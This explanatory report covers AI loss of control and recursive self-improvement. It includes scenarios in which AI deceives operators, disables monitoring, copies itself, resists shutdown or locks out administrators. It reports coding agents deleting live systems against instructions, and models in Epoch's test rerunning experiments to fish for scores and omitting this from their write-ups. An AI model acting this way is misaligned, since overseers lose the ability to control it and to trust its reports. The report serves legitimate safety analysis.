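# When advanced AI could become uncontrollable, and what limits governance should set

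## What do "uncontrollable" and "self-improvement" mean?

In AI safety, loss of control means a situation in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better successors, which in turn develop better successors. The two ideas are separate. A system could slip out of human control without ever improving itself, and a laboratory could in principle run a self-improving system that it is still able to stop. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, notes that reaching self-improvement is not dangerous by itself. What safety researchers fear is self-improvement in combination with rogue AI agents and nobody in charge of them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little supervision.)

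The subject was speculative for decades, but it has become practical because the companies that build the leading AI models now use them for a growing share of the work of building the next ones.

### Losing control

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition instead referred to "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) questioned whether that earlier wording covered cases where people do regain control, but at extreme cost. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

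Other official definitions are much broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken literally, that covers any agent that ignores an instruction, which already happens. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant it so broadly, since the code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", one with a significant impact on the European market.

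Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, the system undermines control by giving its operators false information, disabling the monitoring, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, the system doesn't resist, but people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control, perhaps without noticing. Bengio and colleagues cover only the active form in their chapter on loss of control and discuss over-reliance on AI elsewhere.

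The passive form is easier to picture from ordinary working life. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety. They report that as agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually transfer authority they never intended to give. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) gives the example of a judge who must decide on bail after a fairly opaque AI tool labels the defendant "high-risk". The judge keeps the full legal power to disagree but may never use it.

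Control also comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate their cost in money. They sorted these into three grades by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

*Deviation* is when an agent oversteps its instructions but people can easily stop it. One coding agent wiped an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought the cheapest option when asked only to find it. Stix and colleagues do not count such events as loss of control, though they allow that some may be early warnings of it.

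*Bounded loss of control* means that people eventually stop the system, but at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports barely function. People eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios fall into this category.

*Strict loss of control* means that nobody can stop the system, either at the time or later. The other four scenarios fit this definition because they all end in human extinction, which leaves nobody to regain control.

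The line between the first two grades is about $1.4 billion of damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 US government assessment of which cyberattacks count as national-level events, and adjusted it for inflation. The least damaging of their 12 scenarios causes $30 billion of damage, so a line at $5 billion or $10 billion would have sorted them the same way. The grades are useful vocabulary, but the dollar figures are less firm than they look. Stix and colleagues also use the same economic figure for both severity and persistence, because they lack separate estimates. The scale therefore has no proper place for a system that does little damage but that nobody can remove. It also excludes gradual human disempowerment, so the grades fit the active form much better than the passive one.

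Bollinger and colleagues add that loss of control is a property of the whole system in which a model operates, not just of the model, which any such scale can obscure. The same model may be harmless in a chat window and very hard to stop once it has the passwords to a power grid.

### From Good's machine to fast takeoff

The idea of self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In an essay usually dated to 1965 or 1966, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile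 enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, but the passage doesn't specify how quickly further improvement would happen. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a local jump in capability that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He reasoned that an AI system could redesign the intelligence that does the improving, whereas people have enormously improved their tools and knowledge but have never been able to redesign their own brains.

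Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), turned this into a classification. He called the passage from roughly human-level ability to far superhuman ability the "takeoff", and sorted takeoffs by length: slow ones last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, fast ones minutes, hours or days. He also wrote down what the speed depends on:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

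Optimisation power is the skilled design effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. While people supply the effort, optimisation power grows slowly. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself, so each gain in its ability increases optimisation power again. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as quickly. Much of the later dispute is about whether recalcitrance would rise that quickly.

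"Fast takeoff" now commonly covers both men's timescales, from hours to weeks. The speed matters because a parliament, a regulator or even a company board cannot do much in a week.

The speed of self-improvement doesn't determine how strange the resulting systems would be, a question Conitzer thinks few people have considered carefully. The process might fizzle out, or it might produce a much more powerful version of current AI that is still mostly confined to computers. It might also produce systems that run factories and build robots but reason in terms people can follow, or systems that understand the world in ways people cannot follow at all. In that last case, people could lose control even of an AI that was trying to leave them in charge, because it would learn little of use by consulting them. Conitzer compares such a consultation to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan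 or to Turkey.

### Four stages under one name

Good went straight from a machine cleverer than us to a machine that builds its successors. But AI research consists of many different jobs, and machines can take them over one at a time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work roughly between two professions. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor the experiments, find bugs and assemble the data.

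Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work down further, into more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end). The ratings roughly match four stages that people often conflate in public discussion.

| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do | Nearest Epoch AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tool | Look things up, help with code, speed up parts of a task | Choose the questions, drive the work, review everything | 1 to 2 |
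| Most research tasks | Carry out large chunks of the work | Direct it closely, make the decisions, fit the pieces together | 3 |
| Leading under human approval | Complete most of the work from a high-level request | Set goals, supervise, correct course, approve results | 4 |
| Closed loop | Propose, build, test and adopt changes to themselves or their successors | Nothing that the process needs | 5 throughout |

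The first three stages are all forms of automated AI research, and only the last is the closed loop. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for that last stage, where an AI system "proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes" without human involvement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term in much the same way in *When AI builds itself*, where it wrote of its own progress, "We are not there yet." Others use the term more loosely. Conitzer recalls that a working group met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable, but found that it first had to agree on what the term meant. He remarks that if the term covers any process that AI speeds up by doing some of the steps, then recursive self-improvement already seems to be happening.

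Some impressive demonstrations do not belong to any of the later stages. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, gave a commercial AI system a single prompt to train a language model from scratch, and it did. When asked to improve the result, it tried various changes, with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the one that built it, so the process was not recursive. Systems that get better with use are not necessarily recursive either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three cases: an agent that revises its work within one session and keeps nothing, a system that carries updates over into later sessions, and a system that changes how it generates, evaluates and accepts future updates. Only the third is recursive development, however large the gains from the other two.

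Between the second stage and the third, AI takes over the scientist's part of the job. An OpenAI employee whom Scribner cites describes AI systems that run experiments "as directed by humans", which is the second stage. At the third, people give a broad instruction and judge the results. Ginns and colleagues report that Anthropic now says AI leads 26% of its AI research and development. A single percentage can mislead, though, because Epoch AI rates individual tasks, while the closed loop is a property of the whole process. A laboratory might run fifty-nine of sixty tasks without people and still depend on them completely for the sixtieth. Whether the loop is closed therefore depends on the lowest rating among the essential tasks. It is hard to tell which tasks are essential from a list of what people do now because, as Epoch AI points out, AI systems doing research might not need to do some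 of them, such as writing memos for colleagues.

The step from the third stage, where somebody has to approve the next model, to the fourth, where nobody does, can be hard to see. Conitzer worries that the people who sign off may gradually stop understanding what they are approving, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. If experienced judges already defer to a simple risk label, an engineer is unlikely to overrule a system that knows far more than the engineer does about the still more capable system it proposes to build. This would be passive loss of control inside the laboratory. The company could be in a closed loop in practice while its records still showed the third stage.

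### Boundary conditions

In governance, a boundary condition is a limit on development that a company, a state or a group of states sets in advance. The more usual way to handle risk is to weigh it against benefits case by case, considering how useful an agent is, how much damage it could do and which safeguards are worthwhile. A boundary condition prohibits development past the limit however large the expected benefit, at least until whoever set the limit changes it.

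The two approaches, graded risk management and boundary conditions, can be used together. *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts to build itself", 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, sets out five levels of self-improvement with duties that increase at each level. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra rules. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and those that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audit. The boundary condition applies to the fifth level, full recursive self-improvement, which the essay would in principle forbid anyone to develop unsupervised.

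Such a limit could be based on harms already observed or on the possibility of losing control. People know what observed harms look like and can estimate how much damage they do, and anyone can check a proposed rule against the record to see whether it would have helped. The argument for the second basis is that if nobody can repair some outcomes, a limit set only after the first example comes too late, so it has to be set well short of the outcome. Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty behind this choice an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

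The readings can lead to different limits after the same event. Bollinger and colleagues recount that in December 2025 an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage. Someone who bases limits on observed harm would restrict what agents may delete. If the concern is possible loss of control, the length of the outage matters less than the agent's choice of a drastic step that nobody had asked for. The next question would be where else such agents have the same freedom, starting with the laboratories that build their successors.

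## How much AI research do AI systems now do themselves?

As of December 2026, no AI company has reported a closed loop. At the leading laboratories, AI systems write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and development has sped up, but people still choose what to work on and decide which results to believe. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic showed METR internal data that AI companies almost never show outsiders.

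### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had evaluators working inside Anthropic, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

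Models go from failing most benchmarks to scoring nearly perfectly on them within a year or two, so the evaluators needed a longer-lasting measure to compare progress over several years. They used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch AI publishes.

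The slope of such an index can show whether progress has sped up, though the points mean little in themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of posts that replots the data, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15.

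METR's overall judgement allows a wider range than that interval. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the 1.9 comes from a baseline that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are less reliable.

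The shape of the curve is also disputed. Mythos is a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, and fitting a straight line to the data could make a single jump in size look like faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained this way, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has still accelerated, but by less than the headline figure.

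### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

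Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and, by METR's account, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

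Bot Mutiny lists two further weaknesses, both of which METR disclosed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also says that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Even so, in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

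The blogger nostalgebraist has offered a rival explanation that does not depend on AI systems doing research. In late 2024, OpenAI began training models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which lets a model try things and rewards the attempts that work. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated at about that time on three of four measures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that this acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models accelerated a year later and by about as much, with their rate of improvement roughly doubling. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough. The second may therefore be the same gain from reasoning, which Anthropic's models got later.

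This objection is serious, and it is consistent with METR's own view that other factors contributed in late 2025. METR could still be right about the current pace if, as it believes, one cause started the acceleration and another sustained it. But its reasons for believing this are redacted, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's share of the acceleration. A useful test would be whether a company that had already made its gains from reasoning sped up again once its agents got better.

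### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI is such a company, and in November 2026 it published a record of its progress. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the figures help competitors, but that the industry urgently needs shared safety measures. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

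log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text the model was not trained on, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions give a lower value.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because each further multiplication of computing power normally reduces loss by less.

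The acceleration is real, but its cause is disputed. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that publicly known events explain most of it. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then caught up on unused computing power, progress would have accelerated sharply when it did. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, only that any alternative has to be better.

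A sevenfold change in the loss also doesn't mean a sevenfold change in what models can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning because they come after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in a reply that includes his own company's curve (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI also measured the loss on its own code, so the figures may reflect programming ability more than anything else.

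*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Yet the capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, METR researchers suggested that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output. A model that predicts text much better may gain less than expected from writing at greater length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this explanation as a hypothesis. For now, OpenAI's record shows that pretraining has sped up a great deal, but not that AI caused the speedup, so it can't settle whether METR or nostalgebraist is right.

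### What the companies count

Companies also publish direct measures of how much work AI does for them. Code is the easiest to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as they did in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) warned in a July note that lines of code are difficult to translate into research productivity. The count doesn't measure whether the code was needed, and it excludes everything researchers do apart from coding.

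Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each new line of code is as good as an old one, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he considered. Some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Another comment there shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each used to take half the time. Even instant coding could then only double total output, including code, because the other work would still take as long as before. For the amount of code to rise eightfold with fixed proportions, coding would have to have taken at least seven-eighths of the time. That seems unlikely for researchers, so either AI has also sped up much of the other work or much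 of the new code adds little.

The 26% of research that Anthropic says AI leads is a more relevant measure, because leading a piece of work involves more than typing it. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work already automated. Companies usually automate the easy parts first, so the share could level off well below 100%.

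In OpenAI's most striking demonstration, a model did a whole job rather than a share of one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a brief prompt, and the model then worked out training settings, selected processors and ran the script for the later stages of Luna's training. Two years ago this would have taken a team of engineers. It is still engineering, though, because running a training script well doesn't require inventing a better training method. Luna was also the smaller model, so Sol was not building its own successor.

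Staff surveys try to measure AI's whole effect on a researcher's work. Anthropic employees estimated that Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, made them four times as productive, and informal reports now put the gain from internal models at about twelvefold. People are poor judges of their own productivity gains. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that a third party should question the staff instead, and that Anthropic could reasonably stop publishing such results if it did not trust them.

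METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured speed directly instead of relying on people's opinions. Participants had eight hours of active human work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and it didn't compare either model with a person working alone. But the improvement from one model to another within the same year is large, and random assignment makes it much harder to attribute to other causes than a speed-up reported in a survey.

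The twelvefold figure is more compatible with a doubling of progress than it seems. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment, reasons backwards from the doubling in three steps.

Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. Since compute growth has not sped up, faster algorithmic progress must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms supplied half to two-thirds of earlier capability growth, they must now be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

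Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

research progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing at its previous rate, making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes more effort each month. Cotra's final estimate is roughly ten times as much labour, which she calls very uncertain.

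The result depends heavily on the use of a square root. If labour matters more than experiments, a much smaller gain in researchers' output is enough to double overall progress. The agreement with staff reports also supports the result less than it appears to, because those reports are informal and the surveys before them had the faults that METR described. Still, the argument is broadly right that when computing power grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output.

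### Tests of open-ended research

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a direct test of whether AI can do research on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a training method, from the first idea to the final write-up. For comparison, Epoch chose a method that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

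GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods already available to the model. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

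Both models also misreported what they had done. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omitted its own repeats. A laboratory that adopted such results without checking them would be using methods in its next model that had only appeared to work by chance.

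Newer models, which probably had the human paper in their training data, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does coming up with them. The result covers only one method from one field. They add that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

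Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% by the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee. The six included the two highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of index METR based its estimate for Anthropic on.

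### Why both can be right

The index rises quickly because benchmarks consist largely of well-specified tasks, in which somebody has already decided what the problem is and how to recognise a solution. A model can then try many approaches and keep whichever scores best, and a developer can use the same sort of score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Even very hard problems can be well specified. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, in September 2026. Mathematicians had stated it precisely long before, and a computer could check the proof.

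Choosing a research problem has no such score, and neither does judging whether a result is meaningful. The models' failure on Epoch's test is informative because they did have a score to improve. The score was a proxy for something harder to define, finding a method that trains better models, and the models raised the score without finding such a method. An honest researcher who saw the same gain would have asked whether it would hold up in a fresh run.

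Cheating also distorts measurements of well-specified work. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, R&D World reports 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discards attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. METR (2026) said the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating, and did not consider any of the three figures robust. It also concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible.

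Timing and resources may partly explain the gap between METR's findings and Epoch's. METR's data on Anthropic ran to the end of October and included unreleased models, whereas Epoch's main test used models that were no longer the newest when it published. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that companies run their models with far more computing power than outsiders can afford. A test with 3,000 processor hours could therefore miss abilities that show up inside a large laboratory.

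A larger part comes from the difference between helping a researcher and replacing one. If AI makes a fraction *s* of someone's work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If choosing problems and judging results used to take a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI doesn't speed up that part, the whole job can go at most five times as fast. A tenfold gain, like the one Cotra infers, would mean that no more than a tenth of the old work still takes as long as before. So either choosing and judging took no more than a tenth of a researcher's time, or AI has made people quicker at that as well. The second is quite possible. Epoch showed that models judge badly when left alone, but a researcher with an AI assistant can still review more experiments in a morning, and drop the bad ones sooner, than one without.

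People do fewer of the steps than they did a year ago, but the process can't yet run without them. They decide which questions are worth pursuing, what an agent should try to improve, which ideas get a large share of the computing power, and which changes go into the next model. They also have to check whether reported gains are real, since Owen and Bye found that the write-ups could not be taken at face value, and this work grows as agents produce more results. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions entirely by itself in the most important parts of model training. However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", which suggest that such contributions could come soon.

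## When would AI-driven research speed up beyond human reach?

AI research keeps accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even though researchers use up the easy improvements first. If better tools speed up a laboratory only once, its progress continues at a faster but steady pace.

### The feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how the loop works in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Researchers find an algorithm that reaches the same ability with less computing power. They run it on the computing power they already have and get a more capable model, which then helps them find the next algorithm. But each discovery also uses up an idea. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, as Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

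Economists combine the two effects in one equation:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, L is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If twice as many people do research at once, some of them repeat each other's work, so progress less than doubles. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, much like Bostrom's recalcitrance.

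With a fixed staff, growth slows as A rises, so a laboratory has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace. That changes if AI supplies the effort. Suppose AI does all the research and L grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress now accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A takes about 0.81 times as long as the last if λ−β is 0.3, and about 1.23 times as long if it is −0.3. If the first doubling takes a year, software a thousand times better (about ten doublings) arrives in 4.7 years in the accelerating case and 30 years in the slowing one.

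Taken literally, the accelerating case makes A infinite after 5.3 years, but some resource would run out first. For most of that time, progress is also too slow to count as a fast takeoff. The doubling time falls to a week only after 19 doublings, when the software is already about 500,000 times as good as at the start. A takeoff within weeks would require λ to exceed β by more, or progress to be very fast already when the loop took hold.

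Even fully automated research slows down if β is larger than λ, so Good's intelligence explosion is not inevitable. In Tadepalli's version, research is never fully automated because people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if their share shrinks fast enough.

### What the estimates say

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but their ratio can be estimated from history. When growth is steady, additional effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 means acceleration. Tadepalli estimates that AI software has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. That gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. He compares this with earlier estimates for several kinds of software:

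| Software studied | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The earlier estimate for language models is the most relevant of these to AI research and the most favourable to acceleration. Tadepalli's own ratio is probably too high because he counts only staff as research effort. Laboratories also had far more computing power for experiments each year, and some of the progress he credits to people must have come from that.

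Tadepalli adds a second condition because a large number of weak researchers cannot always replace a strong one. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI gets out of each chip) from capability (which share of the tasks it can do at all). Both have to improve fast enough, because people remain the bottleneck if AI can't take on more of the tasks, and the same chips are spread over more tasks if it does so without becoming more efficient.

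Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, well above 1. The estimate is based on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. But this measures a task's difficulty by its length, and METR's tasks are mostly well specified. Epoch AI's tests suggest that models have more trouble judging whether a result means anything, even though this may not take a person long. The true return could be much lower.

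When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He warns against reading this as a probability. It mainly shows that his estimate is close to the threshold for an explosion. In his central case, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6% would be enough to prevent one. Published estimates of how quickly efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten.

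Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much more productive research becomes for each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their rough calculation, progress sustains itself if each point adds at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain would be only 9% per point.

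They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. A roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points would have reached the threshold. Anthropic's staff now informally report a twelvefold gain, but it comes from later models that presumably score higher too. It also measures individual workers' output, which rises more than research as a whole.

### What could slow the loop

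Tasks that only people can do cap the gain, at fivefold if AI automates 80% of the research. That limit assumes that more of one kind of work can never make up for too little of another. Tadepalli's general formula relaxes that assumption:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With 80% automation, the limit is fivefold if σ is zero and about 62-fold if σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. But 0.61 comes from models of the whole economy, which are based on evidence about capital replacing labour, so it is a poor guide to whether running more experiments can compensate for choosing them badly. A laboratory would also need practically unlimited AI labour to get close to the higher limit.

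Automation is also likely to be uneven, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". If training depends on two algorithms and AI improves only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all the compute. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

Computing power may limit AI-driven research more than the number of researchers does. A company can run more copies of an AI researcher, but all of them need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The dispute is over how far better thinking can reduce the need for experiments, for instance by designing them more carefully or predicting which ones will fail.

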